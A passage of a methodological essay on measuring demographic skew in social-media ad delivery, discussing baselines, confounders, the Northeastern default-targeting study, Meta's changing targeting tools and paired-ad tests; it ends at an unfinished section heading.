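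None of these corrections bears on the cause of a gap, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge they cannot determine without data from the platform.

### The version published in 2026

All these ratios come from the paper's first version, which appeared in September 2025 with the subtitle *Large-Scale Audit of Algorithmic Biases and LLM Profiling Risks*. The version published in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference in April 2026 is subtitled *Uncovering the Invisible Risk of Web Advertising at Scale with LLMs* and concentrates on inferring people's attributes from the ads they see.

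In the later version, Chen and colleagues replace the regression tables with a short summary of what they now call a preliminary examination. They say that socioeconomically vulnerable groups were more exposed to gambling ads, and that exposure to alcohol and political ads differed by age and gender. They give no rate ratios or intervals, and they list education and careers among the categories they examined but report no specific result for it. The figure of 2.89 for job-seekers therefore appears only in the 2025 version.

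The inference results do imply that skew exists, because a model could predict people's traits from their ads better than chance only if the ads differed between groups. Lead author Baiyu Chen makes the same point in *The ads you see reveal a lot about you*, an article from the Australian consumer organisation Choice.

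## Audience composition as a rival explanation

The Australian rate ratios are based on the fraction of ads seen by men that were for gambling. Many other studies instead measure the fraction of people who saw a given ad who were men, which depends partly on how many men use the platform. Even the Australian approach can mislead if men and women use the platform at different times or for different things.

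### The share of a group and the share of an audience

Suppose an ad reaches 100,000 of a platform's million users, and 62% of the people who see it are men. Whether men were more likely than women to see it depends on who uses the platform:

| Men's share of users | Men who saw the ad | Women who saw the ad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 1.63 |
| 62% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 8.9% | 12.7% | 0.70 |

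The ad's audience is 62% male in every row. If the platform's users are evenly split between men and women, a man is 1.63 times as likely as a woman to see the ad. If 62% of users are male, men and women are equally likely to see it. If 70% are male, women are more likely to see it, even though most of the people who see it are men.

The conversion works like this:

Men's chance of seeing the ad ÷ women's chance = (men ÷ women in the audience) ÷ (men ÷ women on the platform)

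A panel lets researchers directly compare the rates at which men and women saw an ad, because they know how many of each belong to the panel and how many of each saw it. Recruiting twice as many men as women does not by itself change the ratio of those rates, although self-selection can. A public ad library gives only the make-up of the ad's audience, so researchers need another source for the make-up of the platform's users.

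The same conversion gives a rate ratio when applied to impressions instead of people. In the study by Northcott and colleagues, men accounted for 79% of the observations of unhealthy food ads and 65% of all ad observations. Dividing 79/21 by 65/35 gives 2.0, so men saw unhealthy food ads at about twice the rate of other members.

### Audiences in ad libraries

An ad library is a searchable public database of the ads on a platform. In the EU, the law requires large platforms to include ads of every kind, and Meta's library shows how many accounts each ad reached, by age and gender.

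In *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues (2026) studied 1,574 ads in Belgium for video games with gambling-like features, such as paying for a random reward. Men made up 62.0% of the accounts reached and women 37.1%, although 91.5% of the ads did not single out either gender. The researchers suggest that this imbalance may be a sign of algorithmic bias, but that it could be harmless if men are more interested in the games. They do not compare the 62% with the share of men among Meta's Belgian users, so the figure alone doesn't show that men were more likely to see the ads.

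A larger imbalance is harder to explain by composition. *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women* (Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 411 ads from gambling companies licensed in Ireland. By the library's counts, these ads reached 12.7 million men and 5.5 million women. Ninety-one of the ads targeted only men, and leaving them out lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 2.0. Composition could account for all of the remaining gap only if two-thirds of the users in Ireland were men. That is unlikely, so the ads probably reached men at a higher rate, though not necessarily at twice the rate.

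These totals also need careful interpretation because Ireland has only about 5 million people. The library counts each account once per ad, and the researchers added up the counts for all the ads, so a man who saw 20 different ads is counted 20 times. The totals are therefore closer to a measure of intensity than of coverage.

Composition can also distort comparisons between age groups. In the Irish data, the ads reached 2.7 men for every woman at ages 25 to 34 but only 1.9 at ages 55 to 64. Part of this decline may arise because older users of these platforms are more likely to be women. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Spain in which men and women are almost equally common among users aged 25 to 34, while at ages 55 to 64 there are four men for every five women. If Ireland had the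 same mix, adjusting for it would change the ratios to 2.8 and 2.4 and remove more than half of the apparent decline.

Some studies describe the audience an ad reached as the advertiser's choice. In *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) count an ad as targeting women or men if that group received at least 60% of its impressions. By this rule, 14.2% of the parties' ads targeted women and 12.8% targeted men, which the researchers call a mild preference for targeting women.

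The rule is lopsided unless men and women receive equal numbers of impressions overall. If 55% of all impressions went to women, an ad would pass the 60% threshold for women once it reached them at 1.2 times men's rate. To pass the threshold for men, it would have to reach them at 1.8 times women's rate. Even with a correct baseline, the rule would measure only who saw the ads and could not show whom the parties chose to target.

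In *Advertisers Jump on Coronavirus Bandwagon*, Mejova and Kalimeri (2020) found that US charities' coronavirus ads reached more women than men, especially women aged 65 and over. The researchers could not tell whether the charities had targeted women or already had mostly female audiences. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) avoids platforms' own transparency data, on the grounds that such data are often too limited to show the platform's role.

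### Comparing ads with each other

Comparing the audiences of two ads removes the need for a platform baseline, because the platform's make-up affects both. Ads for the fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls Online* reached 15.3 Belgian men for every woman, while ads for the puzzle game *Gossip Harbor* reached 8.9 women for every man. Neither game's ads targeted a gender. The first game's ratio of men to women is about 136 times the second's, whatever the gender mix of Meta's Belgian users. Audience composition could help explain this difference only if the ads were competing for very different parts of the user base, such as different age groups.

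Bär and colleagues applied this idea to over 110,000 political ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. They kept only ads that were not targeted by gender and compared populist parties' ads with other parties' ads in the same country. Their regression also adjusted for the ages targeted, the timing, the ad's content, and whether it ran on Facebook, Instagram or both. As a check, they replaced the country terms with each country's share of male users, and populist ads still reached more men.

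The outcome in the regression is the male share of an ad's audience minus the female share, and it was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist ads. Moving one point of the audience from women to men changes this measure by two points, so the male share was about 3 points higher (55% instead of 52%, for example), not 6 points as reported in the abstract.

The comparison rules out some, but not all, explanations based on audience composition. Bär and colleagues had no data on targeting by interest or location, so they could not have detected, for instance, a party that reached more men by aiming its ads at people interested in hunting, without selecting a gender. They acknowledge that observational data cannot establish a cause, but they conclude that algorithmic delivery plays a central role.

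In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam call their results "audience exposure" or "delivery patterns", not targeting. Their measure, positive pointwise mutual information, also has a baseline built in:

Association = log (group's share of a topic's audience ÷ group's share of the audience for all topics)

If young adults make up 10% of the audience for all political ads in Florida but 20% of the audience for housing ads, the ratio is 2 and the association is positive. If they make up 10% of both, the association is zero, however few young adults use Facebook. If they make up less than 10% of the audience for housing ads, the association is negative and is set to zero.

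The baseline is other political ads, which may also be skewed. If most political ads in Florida went mainly to older people, a housing ad that reached all ages equally would appear skewed towards younger people. Because the measure sets negative values to zero, it cannot show which groups saw fewer ads on a topic than expected.

### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the US state agency's small-business campaign on Google Search, one set of ads was optimized for clicks. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55% of those ads' impressions. The ads were therefore skewed towards men relative to the state's population, which is half female.

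Corpus and Koenecke also cite an estimate that 58% of the platform's users are male. By that figure, men received about 11% fewer impressions per user than women did. The population is the right baseline for judging whether the campaign met the agency's goal, but judging how Google's system distributed the ads requires a baseline of the people who were available to see them. The 58% estimate may not describe that group, because the ads appeared only to people who searched for business terms, and their gender mix could differ from that of all users.

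When the people available to see an ad differ from the intended audience, the result can look just like biased delivery. Imana and colleagues asked Meta to show their ads to lists of people with equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people. Even with Meta's system for reducing demographic gaps switched on, men received only 45% of the impressions and Black people 42%.

The skew arose before delivery, when Meta matched the names on the lists to accounts. It found accounts for a larger share of the women than of the men, and for a larger share of the white people than of the Black people. The matched audience was 45% male and 43% Black, almost exactly the same as the delivered audience. Comparing the delivered audience with the original lists would therefore have shown a skew that the delivery system had not caused.

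### When groups use a platform differently

A panel provides its own baseline, but the gaps it records can still come from how people use the platform. For example, gambling ads might make up 3% of everyone's evening feed and 1% of everyone's daytime feed, perhaps because bookmakers advertise around evening matches. In this example, men would see 80% of their ads in the evening and women 40%.

| | Evening ads | Daytime ads | Gambling share |
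|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8% |

The rate ratio is 1.44, though neither the bookmakers nor the platform used gender. Ad share doesn't remove this gap, because it adjusts for how many ads people saw, not when. The gap disappears if the researchers compare men's and women's ads separately for evening and daytime. They could also weight both groups to the same mix of hours. With 60% of ads in the evening, both would have a gambling share of 2.2%.

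If gambling ads are three times as common in the evening as at other times, timing alone can produce a ratio of at most 3, and only if men see all their ads in the evening and women see none then. The Australian ratio for men and gambling ads was 2.25. If men still saw 80% of their ads in the evening, women would have to see only about 8% of theirs then for timing alone to produce that ratio. A difference that large seems unlikely, so timing might explain part of such a gap but probably not all of it.

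### What to adjust for

Timing is one of several differences that can create a gap:

| Difference | How it could raise men's gambling share | How to adjust for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Men browse more in the evening, or more of them were active during a big sporting event | Compare ads from the same hours and weeks |
| Device | Bookmakers buy more space on phones, and men use phones more | Record both devices and compare within each |
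| Sites visited | Betting ads appear beside sports news, which men read more | Compare ads on the same sites |
| Interests | Bookmakers target football fans, and more men are fans | Ask about interests when people join |
| Income | Bookmakers' ads go mainly to people in one income bracket, and more men are in it | Compare people in the same bracket |

The Australian browser extension recorded the time of each ad, so researchers could adjust for time of day without collecting more data. It worked only on computers, which happened to keep the type of device roughly constant, so device type is less likely to explain differences between groups.

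Adjusting for a difference that results from gender can hide part of the effect of gender. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women follow football pages, and gambling ads make up 4% of the ads that followers see and 1% of the ads that other people see. Gambling ads then make up 2.8% of the ads men see and 1.6% of the ads women see, a ratio of 1.75. The ratio is 1 among followers and among non-followers, so adjusting for whether people follow football pages removes the gap.

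If boys grow up with more encouragement than girls to follow football, then following football is one of the ways in which being male leads to seeing more gambling ads. A researcher measuring the overall effect of gender on exposure should therefore not adjust for interest in football, but a researcher testing whether the ad system treats male and female football fans differently should.

We cannot tell from the data which is right, because the arithmetic is the same in the football and evening examples. Gender could affect even time of day, for instance if women spend more of their evenings looking after children. Age is a safer adjustment when comparing men and women, because gender does not change anyone's age.

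Interest data need particular care when they come from the platform rather than a questionnaire. If Facebook labels a man as interested in betting partly because he is a man, comparing him only with women who have the same label will hide Facebook's use of gender. Someone who sees many betting ads and clicks on a few may also receive the label as a result. Asking participants about their interests before recording starts avoids both problems.

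In the European election study, Bär and colleagues adjusted for the images and emotional tone of each ad. If Meta's system shows populist ads to men because of how those ads look, this adjustment removes part of the system's effect from the estimate. When they left out the controls for images and age targeting, the estimate changed in size, but populist ads still reached significantly more men.

A useful report would give the unadjusted ratio first, then show how it changes with each adjustment. If the ratio fell from 1.75 to 1 after adjusting for football, readers would learn that men saw more gambling ads and that football accounted for the gap. A table with only the adjusted ratio would suggest that there was no difference.

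### Sending everyone to the same websites

Researchers can also remove some of the differences before collecting data. Zeng, Kohno and colleagues (2022) did this for ads on ordinary websites in *What Factors Affect Targeting and Bids in Online Advertising*. In December 2021 they paid 286 Americans, recruited to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, to install a browser extension and visit the same ten websites in random order. The extension loaded each site twice. All the visits took place within 11 days, so a change in advertising over the year could not be mistaken for a difference between groups.

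The participants used their own browsers, with their usual browsing histories, so advertisers could still treat them differently. The researchers collected 41,032 ads and sorted 31,407 of them into 52 categories. They then tested whether each category was more or less common than expected on each website and in each demographic group:

| Comparison | Significant deviations | Comparisons tested | Share |
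|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 202 | 470 | 43% |
| Gender | 12 | 72 | 17% |
| Ethnicity | 23 | 235 | 10% |
| Age | 20 | 235 | 9% |

The mix of ads depended far more on the website than on the visitor's demographic group. Education ads made up 11% of the ads on US News, which is known for its college rankings, but less than 3% on each of the other nine sites. If students had visited US News more often than other people, an ordinary panel would have recorded a gap in education ads between the two groups even if advertisers knew nothing about the visitors.

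Some differences between men and women remained. Women saw more ads for clothing and beauty products, and men saw more for gaming, digital news and phone service. The choice of website could not have caused these differences, but interests could have. Zeng and colleagues suggest that advertisers may have targeted interests loosely related to gender, but had no data on the targeting. They also put men's and women's clothing in a single category, which could have hidden a much larger difference.

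The statistical tests treated the ads as independent, but each participant contributed more than a hundred on average, and the top 5% of participants (about 14 people) saw 26% of the fitness ads. Some of the 12 significant results for gender may therefore be less certain than they look. This problem affects the website results less, because the same people visited every site.

Holding the websites constant also limits the results to the ads people see on the same pages, rather than those they see in an ordinary week. If men see more betting ads because they read more sports news, this design leaves out that part of their real exposure.

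Each person's Facebook feed is different, so there is no shared page for panel members to visit. Researchers could instead ask every member to scroll through 100 posts on the same kind of phone at eight o'clock each evening, and record their normal use for the rest of the day. If a gap between groups in the ads they saw appeared only in normal use, it would point to differences in when, how or how much people used Facebook. If the gap also appeared in the fixed sessions, it would need another explanation, such as interests, the advertisers' targeting or the platform's delivery.

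## Telling the advertiser's targeting from the platform's delivery

An advertiser's targeting cannot explain a gap between groups if the advertiser let everyone see the ad. Researchers can exclude every ad with targeting and check whether the gap remains among the rest. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* reports the main attempt to do this, with ads from 2021 and 2022. Older people and men still saw more problematic ads, and the researchers inferred that Facebook's delivery algorithms played a significant part. That inference depends on several assumptions, and Meta's later changes to its ad tools have made some of them harder to meet.

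### The panel and the ads its members disliked

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and through Facebook ads. Recruits had to use Facebook for at least ten minutes a day on a computer, without an ad blocker. Their quotas for gender, race, age and education only partly worked. Of the 132 active panel members, 71 were women, 32 were Black, 16 were Hispanic, 16 were Asian, and 44 were born before 1980.

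Each member took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022 and could earn up to $60. A browser extension adapted from NYU's Ad Observer collected the ads they saw and the targeting explanations for those ads. In monthly surveys, members reported what they liked and disliked about a selection of the ads.

The paper classes deceptive, clickbait, potentially prohibited and sensitive ads as "problematic". Panel members disliked about half of the ads they rated in each of the first three categories and 44% of the sensitive ones, compared with 29% of neutral ads. Ads for healthcare and for opportunities such as jobs were not disliked significantly more often than neutral ads.

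All the problematic kinds of ad reached panel members less evenly than neutral ads did. Their Gini coefficients ranged from 0.62 to 0.69, with deceptive ads the highest, compared with 0.48 for neutral ads. Healthcare and opportunity ads also had coefficients of about 0.6, so uneven delivery was not limited to ads that people disliked.

### Differences across all the labelled ads

To compare groups, the researchers calculated the share of each member's ads that were problematic and fitted a linear regression:

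Share = baseline + one adjustment for each attribute

The baseline was 12%, the predicted share for a white, non-Hispanic man born in 1980 or later without a degree. Each adjustment adds or subtracts percentage points, whereas the Australian rate ratios multiply. Being born before 1980 added 5.1 points, bringing an otherwise identical man's share to 17.1%. Being a woman subtracted 6.4 points, and financial ads accounted for 4.5 of those points.

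The older members' extra ads included more clickbait and more deceptive ads. Black members also saw more clickbait, by 1.3 points. These gaps could have come from the advertisers, Facebook or the members.

### What the advertisers had chosen

The researchers next asked Facebook's ad-buying interface how many people each ad's targeting would allow it to reach. These are the median eligible audiences:

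| Kind of ad | Median eligible audience |
|---|---|
| Clickbait | 168 million |
| Sensitive: financial | 154 million |
| Neutral | 118 million |
| Healthcare | 83 million |
| Potentially prohibited | 83 million |
| Sensitive: other | 50 million |
| Opportunity | 37 million |

Facebook has more choice over who sees an ad when the eligible audience is larger. It therefore had more room to shape the audience for clickbait than for job ads, whose advertisers had already narrowed the eligible audience. However, the size of an audience does not show who is in it, since 130 million people could be a fair cross-section of American users or everyone above a certain age. The interface also gave no size estimates for ads aimed at custom audiences, such as uploaded customer lists, which advertisers used for about a quarter of the ads.

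Age was the most common targeting option. Advertisers used it for half the ads, compared with 27% for interests and 12% for gender. They included older people in their targeting more often for clickbait, deceptive and financial ads than for neutral ads. The researchers take this as evidence that advertisers were actively seeking older users.

Clickbait advertisers may include older people in their target audiences more often than other advertisers do simply because they set fewer age limits. An ad with no age limit includes 60-year-olds, whom an ad for people aged 18 to 40 would exclude. The large audiences for clickbait and financial ads fit this explanation. A high proportion of ads that included people over 50 but excluded people under 30 would be better evidence that advertisers were seeking older users.

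### Ads open to every adult

For 21.2% of the ads, the advertiser had kept Facebook's default targeting of all US adults, or 267 million users. The researchers repeated the regression using only these ads. Each member's share was now the fraction of their default-targeted ads that were problematic, clickbait, and so on.

| Group | Kind of ad | All ads (points) | Default-targeted ads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
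| Born before 1980 | All problematic | +5.1 (2 to 8) | +7.7 (2 to 13) |
| Born before 1980 | Clickbait | +1.7 (1 to 3) | +4.1 (2 to 6) |
| Women | All problematic | −6.4 (−9 to −4) | −5.9 (−11 to −1) |
| Women | Financial | −4.5 (−7 to −2) | −4.6 (−9 to 0) |
| Black | Clickbait | +1.3 (0 to 2) | +1.1 (−2 to 4) |
| Hispanic | Deceptive | +0.5 (−1 to 2) | +2.8 (1 to 5) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. (For older members and clickbait across all ads, the paper's text gives 1.3 points instead of the 1.7 in its table.)

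Being older raises the share by about 40% relative to the baseline, both across all ads and among default-targeted ads. The age gap in percentage points is larger among default-targeted ads because their baseline is higher, at 19.1% instead of 12%. Being a woman lowers the share by 53% across all ads and by 31% among default-targeted ads. This difference would make sense if some financial advertisers aimed their ads at men, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

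Subtracting one column from the other does not isolate the effect of targeting, because the default-targeted ads came from different campaigns, which may have had different products and budgets.

The researchers' conclusion that Black members saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them is also weaker than it sounds. The estimated gap fell only slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.1, in the smaller set of ads. It stopped being statistically significant because having fewer ads made the estimate less precise, which does not show that the gap had gone.

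The researchers also attribute the Hispanic members' extra deceptive ads to Facebook. But the panel had only 16 Hispanic members, and the average panel member had about 50 labelled default-targeted ads. A gap of 2.8 points is therefore roughly one or two extra ads per person, and a few members who happened to see more deceptive ads could have produced it.

Individual shares are also especially unstable here, because a member with only 30 ads would have about six default-targeted ones, and a single clickbait ad would make up 17% of them. The result for older people and clickbait is the best supported, because it involves 44 people and its interval lies well above zero.

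### From a gap to its cause

Ali (2023), in *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, the dissertation of the study's lead author, says the comparison captures "purely skews that arise due to the platform's optimization". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Facebook's explanations show all the targeting that advertisers used.
2. When an explanation shows only the default, every US adult was eligible to see the ad.
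3. Differences in members' own behaviour do not explain the gap.
4. Differences in advertisers' budgets and bids do not explain it either.
5. Facebook's delivery system therefore caused it, by predicting that some groups would respond more than others.

If the targeting record is complete and every adult was eligible to see the ad, the gap between groups must have arisen after the advertiser chose the audience. But delivery also depends on what users do and what rival advertisers pay, so attributing the gap to Facebook's predictions alone requires ruling out those influences.

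### How complete are the targeting explanations?

Earlier research found that Facebook's explanations could be incomplete, naming only one of an advertiser's targeting criteria. The Northeastern researchers say the system has since changed. In their data, 62.7% of the ads with interest targeting listed more than one interest.

That shows Facebook's explanations no longer stopped at one interest, but it doesn't show that they listed every targeting criterion. The researchers also noticed that the data they collected through Facebook's programming interface differed from the summary users saw on screen, so a panel's results may depend on which version it records. Researchers could check for completeness directly by buying ads with known targeting, showing them to panel members and seeing which criteria appear in the explanations.

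It seems unlikely that Facebook routinely hid age limits, since age is among the most common items in the explanations that the Australian Ad Observatory collected. Exclusions are a greater concern, because an explanation that lists only the reasons for including a user would omit them, and some advertisers spend heavily on ads that use them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that in the month before the 2022 US midterm elections, political advertisers spent about $3.7 million on Facebook ads that excluded people interested in the musician Kid Rock.

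Public records do not show how each ad was targeted. Angus and colleagues point out that Meta publishes ads in its library but explains each ad's targeting only to the individual who sees it. The library does list targeting criteria for US political ads, but when Sapiezynski and colleagues used it, it combined the criteria for all of an advertiser's ads over a week. If an advertiser ran two ads and used the interests "NPR" and "Duck Dynasty", a researcher could not tell whether each interest was used for a different ad or both were used for the same one.

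The explanations may also have become less useful since 2022. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, judged that they were not comprehensive and gave users little to act on. They hypothesize that the cause was Meta's move to AI-based targeting, which no longer needs detailed criteria from advertisers.

### Was every adult eligible?

Even when the targeting data are complete, some people may be unable to receive a default-targeted ad because they have blocked the advertiser or removed an interest from their profile. The Northeastern researchers cite estimates that 10% to 19% of users adjust their ad settings. If younger people blocked clickbait advertisers more often, older people would see more clickbait even if Facebook treated both groups the same.

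The researchers could not see members' settings, so they asked members to rate their awareness of them from 1 to 5 and added the answers to the regression. The gaps barely changed, at 5.2 points for older members and 6.6 for women. This is some reassurance, but a person can know about a setting and never use it. The check also covered all the labelled ads, not only the default-targeted ones.

Advertisers can also narrow an audience with exclusion lists, which Meta has since made easier to use. *Meta adds dedicated ad exclusion audiences* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an option for leaving out people who do not want an advertiser's promotions or whom the advertiser cannot legally target. A bookmaker could open its ad to all adults but exclude former customers who had asked for no more gambling ads. If the explanation left out the list, a researcher would count that ad as open to all adults.

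It is hard to see, though, why many clickbait advertisers in 2022 would have kept lists of young people to exclude. The limits of ad budgets also support the researchers' view. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that an ad's budget is rarely large enough to reach its whole target audience, so Facebook has to choose among the people who qualify, and an ad open to 267 million people gives it a very large group to choose from.

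### What members did themselves

Facebook learns from what people click on. Suppose 60% of older people and 10% of younger people often click on clickbait. Clickbait makes up 10% of the ads that frequent clickers see and 2% of the ads that everyone else sees, whatever their age:

| | Frequent clickers | Others | Clickbait share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% |
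| Younger | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% |

The gap is 4 points, almost the same as the measured one, although the system in this example makes no use of age.

The researchers answer part of this objection. Comparing shares instead of counts adjusts for older members spending more time on Facebook, and the question about privacy settings partly captures deliberate choices. Neither adjusts for clicks, though the researchers say that advertisers' targeting and Facebook's optimisation may together create a feedback loop.

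Recruitment could have made the problem worse. Some members joined by clicking on a Facebook ad for the study. If older members mostly joined this way and younger ones mostly joined through Prolific, the older members would be unusually likely to click on ads.

Recording clicks would help to show whether older people receive more clickbait because they click on it. If older people who never clicked on clickbait still received more of it than younger people who never did, their own clicks could not be the reason. Facebook might instead be predicting their tastes from their age, or from other people who resembled them. If the gap appeared only among people who clicked, it would look more like a response to each person's behaviour, though Facebook would still have chosen to show more clickbait to people who click on it.

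### What other advertisers paid

Competition can also produce a gap among default-targeted ads. Suppose there are 100 openings for an ad in older people's feeds and 100 in younger people's. In each set, the default-targeted ad with the highest auction score is clickbait scoring 2 cents in 10 openings and a shop's ad scoring 4 cents in the other 90.

For older people, no other advertiser scores more than 1 cent, so the default-targeted ads always win, and 10% of them are clickbait. For younger people, brands that want young customers score 3 cents in 40% of the openings. These brands outscore the clickbait in 4 of the 10 openings it would otherwise win, but never the shop. Younger people therefore see 6 clickbait ads and 90 from the shop, a clickbait share of about 6%.

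The gap is again about 4 points. This time Facebook predicted the same response from both groups, and the clickbait advertiser offered the same price for everyone. The whole difference came from brands whose ads are not in the comparison.

Comparing ad shares, which the researchers do because they cannot see budgets, does not help here. The brands' bids push out cheap ads more than expensive ones, which changes the shares. To rule out this effect, researchers would need to know the bids or run their own ads at the same time with matching budgets.

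The default-targeted comparison therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. Advertisers' age targeting was probably not the only reason older people on this panel saw more clickbait. Some of the gap arose in delivery, through a mix of Facebook's predictions, users' clicks and competing bids that the panel could not separate.

### Interests that stand in for race or politics

Leaving out every targeted ad, rather than checking only for gender or age targeting, has the advantage of also removing ads that reach a group through a proxy. A proxy is a targeting option that stands in for a characteristic the advertiser does not name.

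Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how well interests on Facebook work as proxies. Facebook had removed options that referred directly to race or political affiliation, the last large batch in January 2022. The researchers took voter records from seven southern states, uploaded lists of up to two million people from each party and racial group, and asked Facebook's ad-buying tools how many people on each list had a given interest. They did not need to run any ads. They then calculated:

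Skew = (share of group A with the interest − share of group B) ÷ (share of group A + share of group B)

About 12.3% of Republicans and 5.2% of Democrats had the interest for the country-rock musician Ted Nugent, so Republicans were about 2.4 times as likely to have it, a skew of 0.40. For The Shade Room, a celebrity news site with a largely Black readership, the skew between white and Black users was −0.88, so Black users were about 16 times as likely as white users to have the interest.

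Advertisers used interests as imperfect proxies for groups, since no interest covered one group and entirely missed another. Republican-aligned accounts used nearly five times as many Republican-leaning interests as Democratic-leaning ones. Democratic-aligned accounts favored Democratic-leaning interests, but less strongly. Not every skewed interest is a deliberate proxy, since a campaign might choose "deer hunting" because its ad is about hunting laws. An interest's skew explained only about 19% of the variation in how spending on it was split between the two parties' advertisers.

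The same problem arises outside politics. Angus and colleagues found clusters of interests that appeared together in the Australian explanations, such as one of console video games. They suggest that these clusters may reproduce categories like gender, race and class. If an advertiser targets people interested in a dozen console games, that choice may lead the ad to reach mostly men, even though the record shows no gender targeting.

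The default-targeted comparison leaves out all such ads, but it cannot remove the effect of an ad's content. A default audience therefore does not prove that the advertiser had no particular group in mind. An advertiser who wants older customers can put a retired couple in the picture, leave the audience open to all adults, and rely on Facebook to find the people who respond. The Northeastern researchers warn that dishonest advertisers could use Facebook's personalisation in this way.

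### Contribution and intent

The Northeastern paper asks whether advertisers or platforms are responsible for the gaps. That wording conflates what caused a gap with whether anyone wanted it.

One way to define the platform's contribution is as the part of the gap that would disappear if Facebook showed each ad to a random selection of the eligible users. This definition includes any gap that arises because older people clicked on clickbait before and so receive more of it, since random delivery would ignore those clicks. It also includes any gap caused by competing bids, although Facebook does not set them.

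Facebook's system could have shown older people more clickbait without anyone at the company wanting it to, because a system that maximises predicted clicks sends an ad to whichever group is predicted to click. Facebook had a policy at the time of ranking clickbait lower, which could have reduced the total amount while the system still sent most of what was left to older people.

Evidence about the platform's intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents showing that staff knew about the gap and decided to leave it. The same caution applies to advertisers. Ali describes the effects of personalisation as independent of the advertiser's intent. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but advertisers who used default audiences may still have cared who saw their ads.

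### When targeting becomes a suggestion

The ads in the Northeastern study predate most of Meta's automation. According to Rijo, Meta released its automated shopping campaigns worldwide in August 2022, a month before data collection ended. Facebook already had a tool that could show ads to people outside the interests an advertiser had picked, but advertisers' targeting choices still mostly limited who could see an ad.

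Many of those limits are now suggestions. Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, describes a setting that expands who can see an ad. Location, language, minimum age and lists of excluded people remain firm limits. But an advertiser who asks for people aged 25 to 35 cannot enforce the upper limit while the setting is on, so a 50-year-old may see the ad.

The setting is also on by default for many ads. Mahon (2025), in *Marketing API*, a post for Meta's developers, explains that from version 23 of the company's ad-buying interface, new ad sets with default targeting use it unless the advertiser turns it off. (An ad set is a group of ads with shared audience settings.)

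This makes it harder to separate targeting from delivery, which the 2023 comparison depends on. Suppose a finance company suggests an audience of people over 50, and Meta's system gives them 80% of the impressions. Younger people could still see the ad, so the suggestion is not targeting in the strict sense. But the system might have found a different audience without it, so the result is not purely Meta's choice.

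If the explanation for this ad lists "over 50", researchers using a panel will mistake a suggestion for a limit and blame the advertiser. If it lists only "all adults", they will group the ad with default-targeted ads and blame the platform. A usable record would have to list firm limits and suggestions separately.

One benefit of automation is that panels should collect more ads with few firm targeting limits as more advertisers leave the audience open. This would make comparisons less noisy than in 2022, but researchers would need to exclude ads where the advertiser had suggested an audience.

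### A separate audience for each image or video

On 19 October 2026 Meta added an option that makes the default category even harder to interpret. *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* (Rijo, 2026) explains that advertisers using Meta's ad-buying interface can now set an age range and gender for each creative (an image or video). But the ad set must stay open to all genders, with a minimum age of 25 or lower and a maximum of 65. Advertisers cannot combine the option with Advantage+ audience.

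Meta's examples include a bank that marks its retirement-planning videos as best suited to people aged 50 to 65 and its savings videos as suited to all ages. A clothes shop could mark pictures of women's sweaters for women and men's sweaters for men.

Meta has not said whether its delivery system treats these choices as firm limits or as hints. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences*, says they could help guide the system, which suggests hints, but also calls them targeting. If the bank's age range is a firm limit, the retirement video has a smaller eligible audience than its ad set, and the advertiser has targeted by age. If it is a hint, every adult in the ad set's audience remains eligible to see the video, and Meta decides how much weight to give the age range.

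A researcher could test whether the age range is a firm limit by buying an ad with this option and checking Meta's report for viewers outside the range. Even a few 30-year-olds among the viewers of a video marked for people aged 50 to 65 would suggest that it is not, provided Meta had their ages right.

The immediate risk for panel studies is mislabeling an ad's targeting. If the targeting explanation describes only the ad set, the retirement video will appear to have been open to all adults, and researchers using the 2023 method would attribute its older audience entirely to delivery. Researchers whose panels record ads after October 2026 therefore need to check whether the explanation covers the individual image or video before they treat any ad as default-targeted.

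## Test ads, automated accounts and platform records

Researchers who buy a test ad choose its audience, budget and content, and the platform reports who saw it. They can therefore isolate the platform's role in delivery, though only for that ad. Panel data doesn't allow this in the same way, because researchers have to work out how other people targeted their ads. Researchers can use automated accounts and platform records to answer other questions, but each source has its own gaps.

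### Two ads for the same audience

In a paired-ad test, researchers run two ads at the same time with the same targeting, budget and objective, and compare who sees each one. Ali and colleagues developed the method in their 2019 experiments on Facebook. In one experiment, they advertised eleven kinds of job to the same list of North Carolina voters for 24 hours. Each job had five versions with different photos, and every ad linked to real vacancies.

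The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and the ads for taxi driver jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. The lumber ads reached 9 men for every woman, while the cashier ads reached about 0.18 men for every woman, so the ratio of men to women was 51 times as high for the lumber ads.

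The mix of men and women on the platform affects both ratios equally and cancels out, as with the Belgian game ads. The pairing makes the comparison stricter because both ads had the same target list and ran during the same hours. If they had run at different times of day, different people might have been online to see them.

### What a pair leaves open

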